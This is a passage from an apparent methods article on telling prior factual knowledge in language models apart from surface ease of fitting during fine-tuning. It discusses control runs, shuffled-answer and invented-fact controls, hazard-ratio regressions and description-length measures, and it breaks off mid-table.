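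They then used the controls to sort the test facts. A fact counted as easy if at least one of three models could predict it after training on other facts: a simple classifier based on word counts, BERT with random parameters, or BERT with random word vectors. Of the 34,039 facts, 10,546 were easy. Compared with handwritten prompts, OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on the easy facts and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the hard ones. The 8.7-point gain on hard facts is much better evidence of elicitation than the 34.1-point gain on easy ones, although some hard facts may also be predictable from the training data in ways the three models missed. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, still describes it as unclear whether optimised prompts add knowledge to the models they test.

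These experiments measured accuracy on new facts. A random network's lack of language is a bigger problem when the outcome is fitting speed, because the network has to learn the template, the spelling of the answers and which words go together. Subtracting epochs cancels this delay if it is equal for all examples, but it may not be. Suppose that many of the Known answers are phrases like "United States of America". A pretrained model can predict most of the phrase after "United", while a random network has to learn every token. The control will then be especially slow on the Known group, and a researcher who relies on the difference of gaps will mistake familiarity with English for knowledge of the facts.

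### Smaller models and earlier checkpoints

A smaller model from the same family, or an earlier checkpoint from the target's own pretraining, already has some command of language, but it may also know some of the facts. In the example with control times of 8 and 10 epochs, suppose the control knows 40 percent of the Known examples and fits these in 2 epochs, as the target does. Its average for the Known examples falls from 8 to 5.6 epochs, and the difference of gaps falls from 5 to 2.6. The control's partial knowledge therefore removes almost half of the effect.

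A researcher can reduce this problem by sampling answers from the control before training and excluding the examples it already answers correctly from both runs' averages. The remaining Known examples will mostly be obscure facts, so the result may not hold for common ones.

Privacy researchers have tested this type of correction extensively. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a model trained on a particular example. A low loss on the example suggests that it did, but a model can also have a low loss on an easy example that it has never seen. Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, corrected for this by subtracting the average score from reference models trained on similar data:

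$$s^{\text{cal}}(h,z)=s(h,z)-\mathbb{E}_{g}\,[s(g,z)],$$

where $h$ is the target, $g$ is a reference model and $s$ is a score that should be high if the model has trained on example $z$. An earlier attack on GPT-2, which they describe, took a ratio instead. It divided the model's perplexity on a text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, by the perplexity of a smaller language model.

The table gives some of their results as AUC, here the probability that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set.

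| Dataset | Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Size of gradient | 0.678 | 0.787 |
| CIFAR-10 | Loss | 0.676 | 0.731 |
| German Credit | Loss | 0.542 | 0.648 |
| ImageNet | Size of gradient | 0.540 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-100 | Confidence | 0.852 | 0.707 |

Calibration usually helped, sometimes by 0.1 or more, but in the last two rows it made the attack worse. The confidence score measures how sure the model is of its top answer, whether or not that answer is right. If the target was confidently right about a training example and the reference model was confidently wrong, the two scores cancelled out. A control run for fitting speed could fail in a similar way if the researcher recorded when the model became confident without checking whether its answer was correct.

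Most of the experiments used one reference model, but using ten raised AUC by up to 0.05. A single control run is likewise a noisy estimate of surface ease.

Later work found a problem with calibration that applies directly to fitting speed. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) explains that easy examples the target trained on and hard examples it did not train on can both have low calibrated scores, so a fixed threshold can't separate them. *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) adds that calibration raises the scores of some untrained examples with medium or large losses that an attacker could have classified correctly without calibration. Similarly, a model might take 1 epoch to fit an easy fact that it already knows, while the control takes 2, and 11 epochs to fit a hard fact that it doesn't know, while the control takes 12.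 Both differences are 1 epoch, and the first cannot be much larger because the control is already so fast. Keeping the raw times alongside the differences makes such cases visible.

Watson and colleagues also made a reference model with less compute by continuing to train the target on other data, so that it partly forgot its original examples. For the gradient score on CIFAR-10, this gave an AUC of 0.762, close to the 0.787 from a separately trained model. This method is riskier for fitting speed, because models can quickly relearn material they seem to have forgotten. A control made this way may no longer produce the facts but still fit them fast, which would hide the effect of the target's knowledge.

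### Relearning in unlearned and retrained models

The best control for a claim about a particular set of facts is a model pretrained the same way but without those facts. Research on machine unlearning uses such a retrained model as its ideal, since an unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the deleted data. If the unlearned model relearns the data much faster than the retrained one learns it, the unlearned model has probably kept some knowledge of the data.

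The unlearned and retrained models train on the same examples, so differences in answer length or format can't explain the result. But one model may learn everything faster than the other, so the comparison also needs a second set of facts that neither model has seen. Suppose the unlearned model needs 40 steps to learn the deleted facts and the retrained model needs 400, while on the new facts they need 200 and 400. The unlearned model is ten times as fast on the deleted facts and twice as fast on the new ones, so only a fivefold advantage is specific to the deleted facts. Measured by subtraction, it needs 360 fewer steps on the deleted facts and 200 fewer on the new ones, so 160 steps of the difference are specific to the deleted facts.

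Retraining a large language model for one experiment is rarely affordable. A cheaper substitute is a fresh network trained to imitate the unlearned model, as in the 2025 experiment described earlier. The two networks behave alike at the start, but only the unlearned model has ever learned the capability.

The comparison can also miss knowledge, because training may first have to undo the suppression, as it did for the lowest-level rule in the artificial-grammar experiment. An unlearned model that relearns no faster than the control may therefore still contain the knowledge it was meant to lose.

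### Permuted answers

Shuffling the answers breaks the link between each question and its answer without changing the learner. The dataset as a whole keeps the same questions, formats, answer lengths and answer frequencies.

The best-known version comes from research on probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe may have found the property in the vectors or learned the task from its own training data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that identified each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data. Each word kept its tag in every sentence, so a probe could learn the task only by memorising which tag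 went with which word. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes did equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 units could memorise random tags almost as well. Its high accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Training on fewer sentences also increased selectivity, which suggests that real tags take fewer examples to learn than random ones. Stopping training early made little difference to selectivity for parts of speech, even when Hewitt and Liang cut the maximum from 100,000 steps to as few as 1,500.

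Their results also complicate the use of untrained networks as controls, because an untrained network can make memorising easier than the trained model does. A linear probe on an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input reached 96.3 percent accuracy on the real tags, compared with 96.6 percent for ELMo's second layer. On the random tags, the untrained network reached 75.7 percent and ELMo's second layer 65.2 percent. The untrained network's vectors preserved the identity of each word better, which made the random tags easier to memorise.

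The choice between differences and ratios matters here too. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) permuted the answers ten times and averaged the results. It used selectivity for a classification task, but for tasks with numerical answers it calculated the share of the control error that the probe removed on the real task:

$$1-\frac{\text{error on the real task}}{\text{error on the control task}}.$$

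Calculated from the table above, this ratio is 90 percent for the linear probe and 63 percent for the probe with 1,000 units. The linear probe is nearly six times as selective as the other probe when selectivity is measured by subtraction, but it scores only about one and a half times as high on this ratio.

For facts, a researcher would shuffle the answers among questions of the same type, swapping only answers of the same length, and fine-tune the target again. Shuffling across types would pair "Where was she born?" with "jazz", which destroys the format as well as the knowledge. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes a similar precaution with probes that read internal states from a model's written reasoning and predict whether copying a state into another run (patching) will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more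 often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

This control can overstate how much prior knowledge speeds up fitting. If the target has already learned the right answer, the shuffled answer contradicts it, so the control run is slowed by that conflict as well as by the lack of a helpful fact. Using the step counts from the earlier table of right and wrong labels, the difference between a known answer and an implausible shuffled one is $102-14=88$ steps, but knowledge saved only $79-14=65$. Shuffling also removes any clue in the names and any rule that connects questions with answers, so the difference includes steps saved by inference from these too.

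A method that does well on random labels may still be using the model's knowledge. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that prompting a pretrained model gave 74.48 percent accuracy on randomly assigned parts of speech, only 19.80 points less than on the real ones. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, prompting would be the worst of the methods compared, which contradicted the paper's other results. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels comes only from the probe. A pretrained model may have internal vectors that make arbitrary associations easy to learn, which helps it fit both real and shuffled answers.

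*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents control tasks as a standard tool for probes. Fine-tuning experiments on prior knowledge could easily use them too. Gekhman and colleagues, for example, report how quickly their model fitted Known and Unknown facts, but not how quickly it would have fitted the same questions with shuffled answers. Their curves therefore show the target gap but not the control gap needed to calculate the difference of gaps.

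### The question removed

Another way to break the link is to train on the answers alone. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, fine-tuned one model on the inputs with their labels and another on the same labels with an empty input. They then compared the two on held-out examples. The pointwise information that the input $x$ provides about the label $y$ is

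$$\text{PVI}(x\to y)=\log_2 g'[x](y)-\log_2 g[\varnothing](y),$$

where $g'[x](y)$ is the probability of the label in the model trained with inputs, and $g[\varnothing](y)$ is its probability in the model trained without them. The second model learns how common each label is, so subtracting its score removes the advantage of common labels.

Removing only part of the input can locate a clue more precisely. Ethayarajh and colleagues did this with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The figures are averages for BERT, in bits of information.

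| Input | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences | 1.188 | 1.064 | 1.309 |
| Both, with the words shuffled | 1.130 | 0.984 | 1.224 |
| Second sentence only | 0.573 | 0.553 | 0.585 |
| First sentence only | 0.032 | −0.016 | −0.016 |

The right label depends on how the two sentences relate, but the second sentence alone provided about half the information. The people who wrote these sentences left clues in their wording, and word order hardly mattered. A model could therefore do well on much of the dataset without the reasoning that the task is supposed to test.

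For factual questions, the equivalent control is to run the fine-tuning three times: with the full question, with the name hidden, and with no question. If the loss on "London" falls equally fast when the model can't see whose birthplace it has to give, a default answer explains the speed. Hiding the name only in a test before training would miss defaults that build up during fine-tuning.

However, the control can't provide a fitting time for most facts. In the earlier set of 100 birthplace questions, 20 have the answer "London" and 80 have unique answers. Without names, all 100 inputs are the same, so the best the model can do is learn the answer frequencies, which gives a loss of 1.61 on "London" and 4.61 on each unique answer. Greedy decoding then always produces "London", so none of the 80 unique answers ever counts as fitted. A researcher has to compare losses instead, which removes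 only the effect of defaults. The comparison doesn't separate facts the model already knew from facts it memorised during fine-tuning, because without names the model can neither recall a fact nor memorise it.

One remedy is to replace each name with a meaningless code that appears nowhere else. The model can then memorise the answers but can't use anything it had learned about the person or any clue in the name. However, strings of digits may be harder or easier to tell apart than names.

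The same work also gives evidence on whether one model can serve as a control for another. On SNLI, different models' PVI for the same examples correlated above 0.80, so examples that were easy for one model were mostly easy for the others. On CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65. All of these models were pretrained, which may have made them more alike. On datasets where even pretrained models differ in which examples are easy for them, a control run in a different model is a poor estimate of surface ease in the target model.

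### Matched invented facts

An invented fact lets the researcher test something the model can't already know while keeping the same target model, template and answer. The question "What is the capital of Toledo District?" could be paired with one about the capital of a district that doesn't exist, also with the answer "Punta Gorda", so that the answer tokens are identical. The invented name should have as many tokens as the real one and suggest the same part of the world, because a clue in only one of the names would distort the comparison.

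Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts for two reasons. The first, mentioned earlier, is that an invented answer about a real subject may revise a known fact. The second is that facts in which both the subject and the answer are invented represent only a small part of the new facts a model encounters in practice. Most new facts concern subjects already covered in its training, as when a model has learned who someone is but not where they were born.

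These objections are weaker for a control run. Gekhman and colleagues needed examples typical of new knowledge, whereas a control needs examples that the model doesn't already know but that are otherwise as easy as the real ones. Inventing the subject and keeping a real answer avoids the revision problem. But the second objection still applies, because the model has many associations with a real name and few with an invented one. Those associations could speed up fitting by making the real name easier to distinguish from the others, or slow it down by competing with the new answer.

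Including matched questions for the Unknown examples helps to measure this effect. Suppose the target fits the Known examples in 2 epochs and their invented counterparts in 8, while it fits the Unknown examples in 9 epochs and their counterparts in 10. The gap within the Known group is 6 epochs, but knowledge may not explain all of it, because the Unknown examples also fit 1 epoch faster than their counterparts even though the model supposedly knows none of the answers. The familiarity of real names could explain this 1-epoch gap, as could a few known facts in the Unknown group. Subtracting it from the Known gap leaves 5 epochs, the same as in the first calculation, because both calculations combine the same four fitting times in a different order.

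An alternative control uses facts too recent to have been in the pretraining data. The model can't have stored these facts, though their subjects are real and often familiar. It may still be able to guess them, and it can be hard to find enough that match the main dataset in type and answer length.

Invented facts can also support a claim about a single example. A researcher could make 19 invented counterparts for one fact and check whether the model fits the real fact before all of them. If the real fact were no different from the invented ones, this would happen by chance one time in 20. The counterparts should have different answers of similar length and frequency, since using the same answer for all 20 questions would make that answer common. A test of 1,000 facts would still produce about 50 false positives, so a serious claim about one fact needs more counterparts or a second kind of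 evidence.

### A minimum protocol

No single control removes every confound, but some controls err in opposite directions. Comparing against a smaller model makes the effect of knowledge look too small if that model knows some of the facts, while comparing against unfamiliar invented names often makes it look too large. A minimum protocol can include both controls.

1. Before training, sample the target's answers and sort the examples into Known and Unknown, requiring several correct samples for Known. Check a sample of the labels and remove ambiguous questions. Never form the groups by fitting speed, because the comparison would then be circular.
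2. Write an invented counterpart for every example, with the same template and answer and a similar name. Sample the target on these too. If it often gives the reference answer, the name contains a clue or the answer is a default, and the pair needs replacing.
3. Fine-tune the target on real and invented examples together, so that both kinds share the same batches, learning rate and optimiser. Each example should appear equally often. Use at least three random seeds and test several times in the first epoch, when many Known examples may already fit.
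4. Repeat the run with a smaller model or earlier checkpoint that uses the same tokeniser. Leave out of the averages any real examples that this model already knows, and leave out the same examples for the target.
5. Record the first correct answer and the loss on the answer tokens. Continue long enough for nearly all examples to fit, and report how many never do. Dropping them would shorten the average for the slower group.
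6. Calculate the difference of gaps by subtraction and by ratio, separately for each question type, with an interval for the uncertainty.
7. Run the whole calculation once on two groups of invented facts, one with short answers and one with long answers. The model knows neither, so any sizeable effect means that the correction has failed.

The training schedule matters in the fifth step. In a probing experiment, *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories* (2023) stopped the control task after the same number of updates as the real task, which gives both the same opportunity to learn. When fitting time is the outcome, both runs should have the same schedule but continue until the slower one has fitted its examples. If training stops sooner, the researcher learns only that the control took longer than the limit.

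The required number of examples depends on how much fitting times vary. Suppose the gap in fitting time between a real example and its invented counterpart has a standard deviation of 4 epochs. With 100 pairs in each group, the 95 percent interval around the difference between the groups' average gaps is about 1.1 epochs either way, so an effect of 5 epochs is clear. For a single pair, the interval around the gap is nearly 8 epochs either way, so the same effect couldn't be distinguished from noise. A protocol of this size can therefore establish that a group of examples fitted faster than its surface properties predict, but not which of those examples the model had learned beforehand.

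Matching or regression on the existing run would take less compute, since it needs no new training, but it can adjust only for properties the researcher has measured. The seventh step checks the protocol for false positives. Training a model on chosen facts beforehand makes it possible to check for false negatives too.

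## Can matching or regression remove the confounds?

Matching and regression both adjust an existing fine-tuning run for surface ease. Matching compares only examples that share a surface property, such as the type of question. Regression uses all the examples to estimate how much each property changes fitting time, then subtracts that effect. How often a fact appeared in the pretraining text is especially hard to adjust for, because it can create both surface ease and knowledge.

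### Matching by question type

Gekhman and colleagues matched their examples by relation, so that each of the 12 relations had the same share of Unknown examples. In the dataset that is half Unknown, for instance, half of the country questions and half of the birthplace questions are Unknown.

This was necessary because, by their counts, the two relations that ask for a country make up 27 percent of the Known examples but only 4 percent of the Unknown ones. A simple random draw would have put far more short, common country names in the Known group, which would probably have fitted faster for that reason alone.

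Matching also discards a lot of data. To build equally large datasets from each of the four knowledge categories, Gekhman and colleagues could take only as many questions per category from each relation as its smallest category contained. For one of the country relations, this was 364 per category, although 4,387 of its questions were HighlyKnown. Each dataset ended up with 6,142 of the 81,700 sorted questions.

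Matching by relation still leaves differences in answer length, frequency and ambiguity within each relation. A stricter method is to match on the answer itself, pairing each Unknown example whose answer is "London" with a Known example that has the same answer. This equalises length, token frequency and the answer's frequency in the training set. But it works only for answers that occur several times. Most people's spouses and children have unique names, so for those questions a researcher would have to match on something looser, such as the number of tokens.

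Strict matching also selects unusual examples. A model with no information about someone's birthplace would probably produce "London" at least once in 170 attempts, which would make the example Known. If a "London" example is Unknown, the model is more likely to strongly favour another city. That preference is part of why the example fits slowly, so the matched comparison can exaggerate how much prior knowledge speeds up fitting.

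### Facts with uniform answers

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi avoided much of this problem by choosing facts whose answers all look alike. Their 800 pairs of medical terms and codes included both common and rare terms, but left out terms that curators had never used to describe a disease. They wrote five phrasings of each question, which gave 4,000 prompts per epoch, or 125 steps at a batch size of 32. They trained low-rank adapters with a single set of training settings. Before training, the model's greedy answer was right for 22 of the 800 terms.

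The Llama 3.1 tokeniser always splits a code's seven digits into three tokens, of three, three and one digits (Hier, Platt and Nguyen, 2025, *Prior Knowledge Shapes Success When Large Language Models Are Fine-Tuned*). The answers therefore have the same number of tokens as well as the same template.

The format also makes lucky guesses rare. If the model knew only that codes begin with 000 and picked the other four digits at random, it would have about a 0.5 percent chance of hitting the right code at least once in 50 samples. About 4 of some 740 codes would then wrongly count as latent knowledge, while the actual group had about 60. However, the model may not guess at random. If it gave one well-known code in 5 percent of its answers to every question, the term with that code would pass the test 92 percent of the time. A researcher can check for this by counting how often each code comes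 up for other terms.

Codes of equal length can still differ in how predictable they are. Hier, Platt and Nguyen fine-tuned a Llama model on nearly 19,000 codes for three epochs and grouped 799 terms by how many of the code's three number tokens the original model got right. Accuracy improved for terms with one or two correct tokens but not for terms with none. They interpret a partly correct code as partial knowledge. But the codes they quote as examples all begin with 000, so a model that had learned only to start with 000 would get one token right for each of them. Codes with unusual beginnings would tend to fall in the group with no correct tokens, so part of the difference between the groups may be due to how predictable the codes are rather than to prior knowledge.

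### Hazard ratios

The average fitting time was 2.9 epochs for codes with latent knowledge and 11.4 for the others. But the model never learned roughly 30 percent of the codes without latent knowledge, so those codes have no fitting time. The 11.4 average would be too low whether it left them out or counted them as 20 epochs.

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they solve it with survival analysis. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi applied this to fine-tuning. The hazard in a given epoch is the chance that the model learns a code in that epoch if it has not learned it before. They used a Cox proportional hazards model, which has the form

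$$h(t)=h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+\beta_3x_3+\beta_4x_4).$$

The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can change freely from epoch to epoch. The variable $x_1$ is 1 for a code with latent knowledge and 0 otherwise. The other three variables measure popularity: how often the term appears in PubMed Central (an archive of biomedical articles), how often the code appears there, and how many disease annotations use the term.

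The hazard ratio for each variable is $e^{\beta}$. A ratio of 2 means raising the variable by one unit doubles the hazard in every epoch. The shares of codes still unlearned in two groups are related by $S_1(t)=S_0(t)^{\text{HR}}$. For example, if the model has learned 27 percent of ordinary codes after three epochs, a hazard ratio of 2.72 implies it has learned 58 percent of otherwise similar codes with latent knowledge.

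| Variable | Unit of change | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent knowledge | From no to yes | 2.72 | 1.98–3.73 |
| Disease annotations | One standard deviation | 2.42 | 2.06–2.85 |
| Code in articles | One standard deviation | 1.44 | 1.08–1.93 |
| Term in articles | One standard deviation | 0.96 | 0.89–1.04 |

Latent knowledge clearly predicts faster learning even among codes of similar popularity. This is better evidence than a comparison of averages, and the interval is far from 1. (The abstract gives the ratio as 2.6, a small inconsistency with the table.)

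### Is latent knowledge the strongest predictor?

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi call latent knowledge the strongest predictor because it has the largest hazard ratio, but the ratios are on different scales. The ratio for latent knowledge compares codes that have it with codes that don't, while the ratio for annotations compares codes one standard deviation apart on a logarithmic scale.

The order reverses on a common scale, where the number of annotations has the larger hazard ratio. Only about 60 of the 800 codes had latent knowledge, so the standard deviation of that yes-or-no variable is about 0.27, and its hazard ratio per standard deviation is $2.72^{0.27}\approx1.3$, compared with 2.42 for annotations. Alternatively, comparing a code one standard deviation above the average number of annotations with a code one standard deviation below it gives a hazard ratio of $2.42^2\approx5.9$, compared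 with 2.72 for codes with latent knowledge versus those without.

Neither conversion is the only correct one. The ratio per standard deviation makes latent knowledge look weak partly because few codes had it, although it may matter a great deal for those codes. The study therefore supports the claim that latent knowledge predicts speed, but not that it does so more strongly than annotation count.

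Reducing 50 samples to a yes or no also discards information. A code that the model produces 1 percent of the time has a 39 percent chance of appearing in 50 samples, so the group without latent knowledge probably includes some codes the model weakly knew. The share of correct samples would be a better variable, since codes that were right more often also fitted sooner.

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tested the proportional-hazards assumption, that each hazard ratio stays the same throughout training, and found that it failed as well. They advise reading the ratios as averages over the 20 epochs, but such an average can be misleading. If latent knowledge multiplied the hazard by 5 in the first three epochs and made no difference afterwards, the average would fall between 1 and 5 and might not describe any epoch. It would also depend on how long training lasted.

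In the experiment, the model learned codes with latent knowledge fastest in epoch 2, when it learned 21.1 percent of them. It had learned almost all of them by epoch 10, so the later epochs contain almost no information about this ratio. Separate ratios for the first few epochs and for the rest would be more useful, especially to anyone treating early fitting as evidence of knowledge.

The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because a standard Cox model treats the 800 codes as independent. In fine-tuning, however, every training step on one code also changes the language model's answers about others. Repeating the run with different random seeds would show how much the hazard ratios vary.

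### Frequency creates both knowledge and ease

The regression includes the three popularity measures to remove the effect of surface ease. A code that appeared often in pretraining may have familiar tokens, which would make it easier to learn whichever term it is paired with. But frequent exposure also teaches the language model which term the code belongs to, so adjusting for popularity can remove part of the effect of knowledge that the researcher wants to measure.

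Hier, Platt and Nguyen treat annotation and code counts as one of three measures of prior knowledge, but the Cox model includes these counts as variables separate from latent knowledge. If the counts do measure prior knowledge, then the comparison to find the strongest predictor is partly between two measures of the same thing.

This would be harmless if sampling measured knowledge perfectly, because exposure would then contain no further information about it. Suppose instead that a sampling test and an exposure count each correlate 0.7 with knowledge, and that their errors are unrelated. Suppose also that fitting speed depends only on knowledge, with a true coefficient of 1 when all variables are standardized. A regression of speed on the test and the count then gives each a coefficient of 0.47, even though exposure affects speed only through knowledge.

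Suppose instead that the sampling test is perfect, and that exposure also speeds up fitting by making the tokens familiar. If these effects have suitable strengths, the regression gives exactly the same two coefficients, but now 0.47 is the correct value for knowledge. Leaving out exposure would raise the knowledge coefficient to 0.70 in both situations, which is closer to the correct value in the first but further from it in the second. Both situations produce identical data, so no statistical test on these three variables can distinguish them.

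Adjusting for exposure can also make other confounds worse. If two codes appeared equally often in pretraining and the model learned only one, that code may have been easier to learn. Among codes with equal exposure, prior knowledge may therefore correlate more strongly with unmeasured surface ease than it does across the whole dataset.

The vocabulary comparison by Pericharla and colleagues has the same ambiguity. After identical training, the model had gained 77 percent of the Gene Ontology codes but only 2.5 percent of the phenotype codes, although both kinds of code are arbitrary numbers. Pericharla and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the codes occur in print. In their sample, the Gene Ontology codes appeared about 17 times each in PubMed Central on average, and the phenotype codes about once. The phenotype terms were about three times as common as the Gene Ontology terms,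 so familiarity with the words in the question can't explain the result.

But this doesn't establish that the model already knew the Gene Ontology codes. It produced only 2.5 percent of them correctly before training. In a different sample of Gene Ontology terms, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi found latent knowledge for about 40 of the 379 untrained codes that the model initially got wrong. If the share was similar here, the model had no detectable latent knowledge of most of the codes it learned. In that case, either it knew them too weakly for 50 samples to reveal, or exposure had made the digit sequences easier to memorise.

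Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's results for the 379 untrained codes provide a partial test. The model couldn't memorise these codes during fine-tuning, so a variable that predicts which of them it later gets right probably reflects stored knowledge or guessability. The hazard ratio was 13.67 for latent knowledge and 3.39 per standard deviation for code frequency. For annotation count it was 0.78, with an interval that included 1. This suggests that code frequency captured some knowledge that sampling had missed, while annotation count may have predicted speed on the trained codes mainly because it reflected how easily the model could memorise them.

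The evidence is weak, however. The model got only 22 of the untrained codes right, too few to estimate four effects precisely, and the interval for latent knowledge runs from 4.39 to 42.59. The annotations also differ between the two vocabularies, describing genes and proteins in one and diseases in the other.

### Variables for a better regression

A regression designed to isolate prior knowledge would include more of the surface properties that affect speed.

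| Variable | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Sampled knowledge | Share of correct samples before training |
| Answer length | Number of tokens |
| Answer frequency | Share of training questions of the same type with this answer |
| Default answer | Probability of the answer with the name hidden |
| Clue in the name | Probability of the answer with a similar invented name |
| Help from other examples | Gradient similarity to the rest of the training set |
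| Label quality | Agreement with a second source |
| Exposure | Number of pretraining documents that contain both the subject and the answer |
| General difficulty | Fitting time of the same example in a control run |

The list should include both the default answer and the answer's frequency, because the probability before training would not reflect defaults that develop during training, as in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues.

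The researcher should leave out variables that are themselves effects of knowledge. One is the loss on the answer after the first epoch, which is lower for known answers. A less obvious one is the answer's full starting probability. Knowledge speeds up fitting largely by raising this probability, so adjusting for it would remove most of the effect. The starting probability with the subject's name hidden avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the subject.

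Each question type should also have its own baseline hazard, so that the regression compares country questions only with other country questions. It is safest to report the results both with and without adjusting for exposure. If the effect of knowledge is large either way, the choice matters little. If the effect nearly disappears with the adjustment, we can't tell from the run whether knowledge or familiarity caused the fast fitting.

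### Comparisons that regression can't rescue

Regression needs Known and Unknown examples with similar surface properties. Suppose every Known answer in a dataset has one token and every Unknown answer has five. Regression then cannot determine how much of the speed gap comes from knowledge and how much comes from length. If a few Known answers have five tokens, regression will produce an estimate, but it will depend almost entirely on those few examples. A researcher should therefore first count the Known and Unknown examples at each length and frequency, and restrict the comparison to the range where both occur.

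Comparisons between separate experiments have the same weakness. Pericharla and colleagues trained a model on 200 phenotype codes and found that it gained 2.5 percent. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used 800 codes and almost the same settings, and found that the model learned 71.9 percent. Both runs showed the model each code 100 times, but the second took about 2,500 training steps instead of 625. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi also left out terms without annotations, and they counted a code as learned the first time the model got it right, even if it later got the code wrong. Any of these differences could have contributed, and two runs are too few to separate their effects.

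Even a well-specified regression, like control runs, is more reliable for group averages than for single examples. Suppose it predicts that an Unknown example with certain surface properties will take 8 epochs to fit, with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are normally distributed, the language model will fit about one in ten such examples within 3 epochs. Fitting a particular fact that fast is therefore only modest evidence of prior knowledge.

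## Does counting bits instead of epochs solve the problem?

Control runs, matching and regression all correct a fitting time measured in steps or epochs. Researchers can instead measure how many bits of information the training data must supply to bring out an ability, which should be very few if the model already has it. Counting bits removes the effect of irreducible noise in the labels and doesn't credit a model for memorising its training examples. But a surface pattern that also holds for new examples can produce the same count as real knowledge.

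### Prequential code length

The loss on an answer is in bits if the logarithm is base 2. An answer with a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. The loss is also the length of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone with the same model.

Donoway and colleagues explain the idea with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities and sends it to Bob. Both then train their copies on that answer in exactly the same way, and Alice uses the updated model to encode the next answer. The total length of her messages is the prequential code length,

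$$L_{\text{preq}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log_2 p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ is the model after training on the first $i-1$ examples. In practice, a researcher adds up the losses from the first epoch, each measured just before the update on that example. Later epochs add nothing because Bob already has all the answers.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, applied this measure to Hewitt and Liang's comparison, in which probes learned either real parts of speech or random tags from ELMo's internal vectors. They trained a probe on increasingly large portions of the data and used it each time to encode the next portion.

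| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

On layer 0, the probe's final accuracy was higher on the random tags than on the real ones. The code length was still much shorter for the real tags, because the probe needed far fewer examples to predict them well. Code length therefore reflects a difference in learning that final accuracy does not show. Voita and Titov also found code length more stable than accuracy across ten probe designs.

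The main weakness of counting bits is that the result depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that if the labels contain any irreducible uncertainty, the code length grows without limit as the dataset grows. The size can even change which learner looks better. In their example, the label depends on whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones at certain fixed positions. One learner sees the strings, and the other sees only a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong.

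Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time. The learner with the strings needs 1 bit per label until it has seen about 100 examples, which is enough to work out the rule, and almost nothing afterwards. The learner with the unreliable copy needs 0.47 bits per label throughout. After 100 examples, their code lengths are about 100 and 47 bits, so the shortcut looks better, but after 1,000 examples they are about 100 and 469 bits.

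Whitney and colleagues address this with surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest achievable loss from each term in the sum. The sum then measures only the extra loss from what the model has not yet learned. But the lowest achievable loss is usually unknown, and the definition assumes unlimited data.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss that the trained model actually reaches, which anyone with a test set can measure. They define excess description length (EDL) as

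$$\text{EDL}=L_{\text{preq}}-n\,L_{\text{test}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on fresh examples from the same source. The final model may have trained for many epochs, although the code length covers only the first. EDL is therefore the number of bits Alice sent minus the number she would need to send the answers to $n$ new questions with the final model. Donoway and colleagues interpret it as the information about the task in general that the model absorbed from the training data.

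Suppose a model trains on 1,000 examples. Its loss falls evenly from 3 bits to 1 bit per example over the first 200 and then stays at 1. The first 200 examples take 2 bits each on average, or 400 in total, and the other 800 take 1 bit each, so the code length is 1,200 bits. Another 1,000 fresh examples would take 1,000 bits at 1 bit each, so the EDL is 200 bits.

Suppose half of the questions have two equally common right answers. This adds 1 irreducible bit to each of those questions, or 0.5 bits per example on average.

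| | Code length | Cost of 1,000 fresh examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1,200 | 1,000 | 200 |
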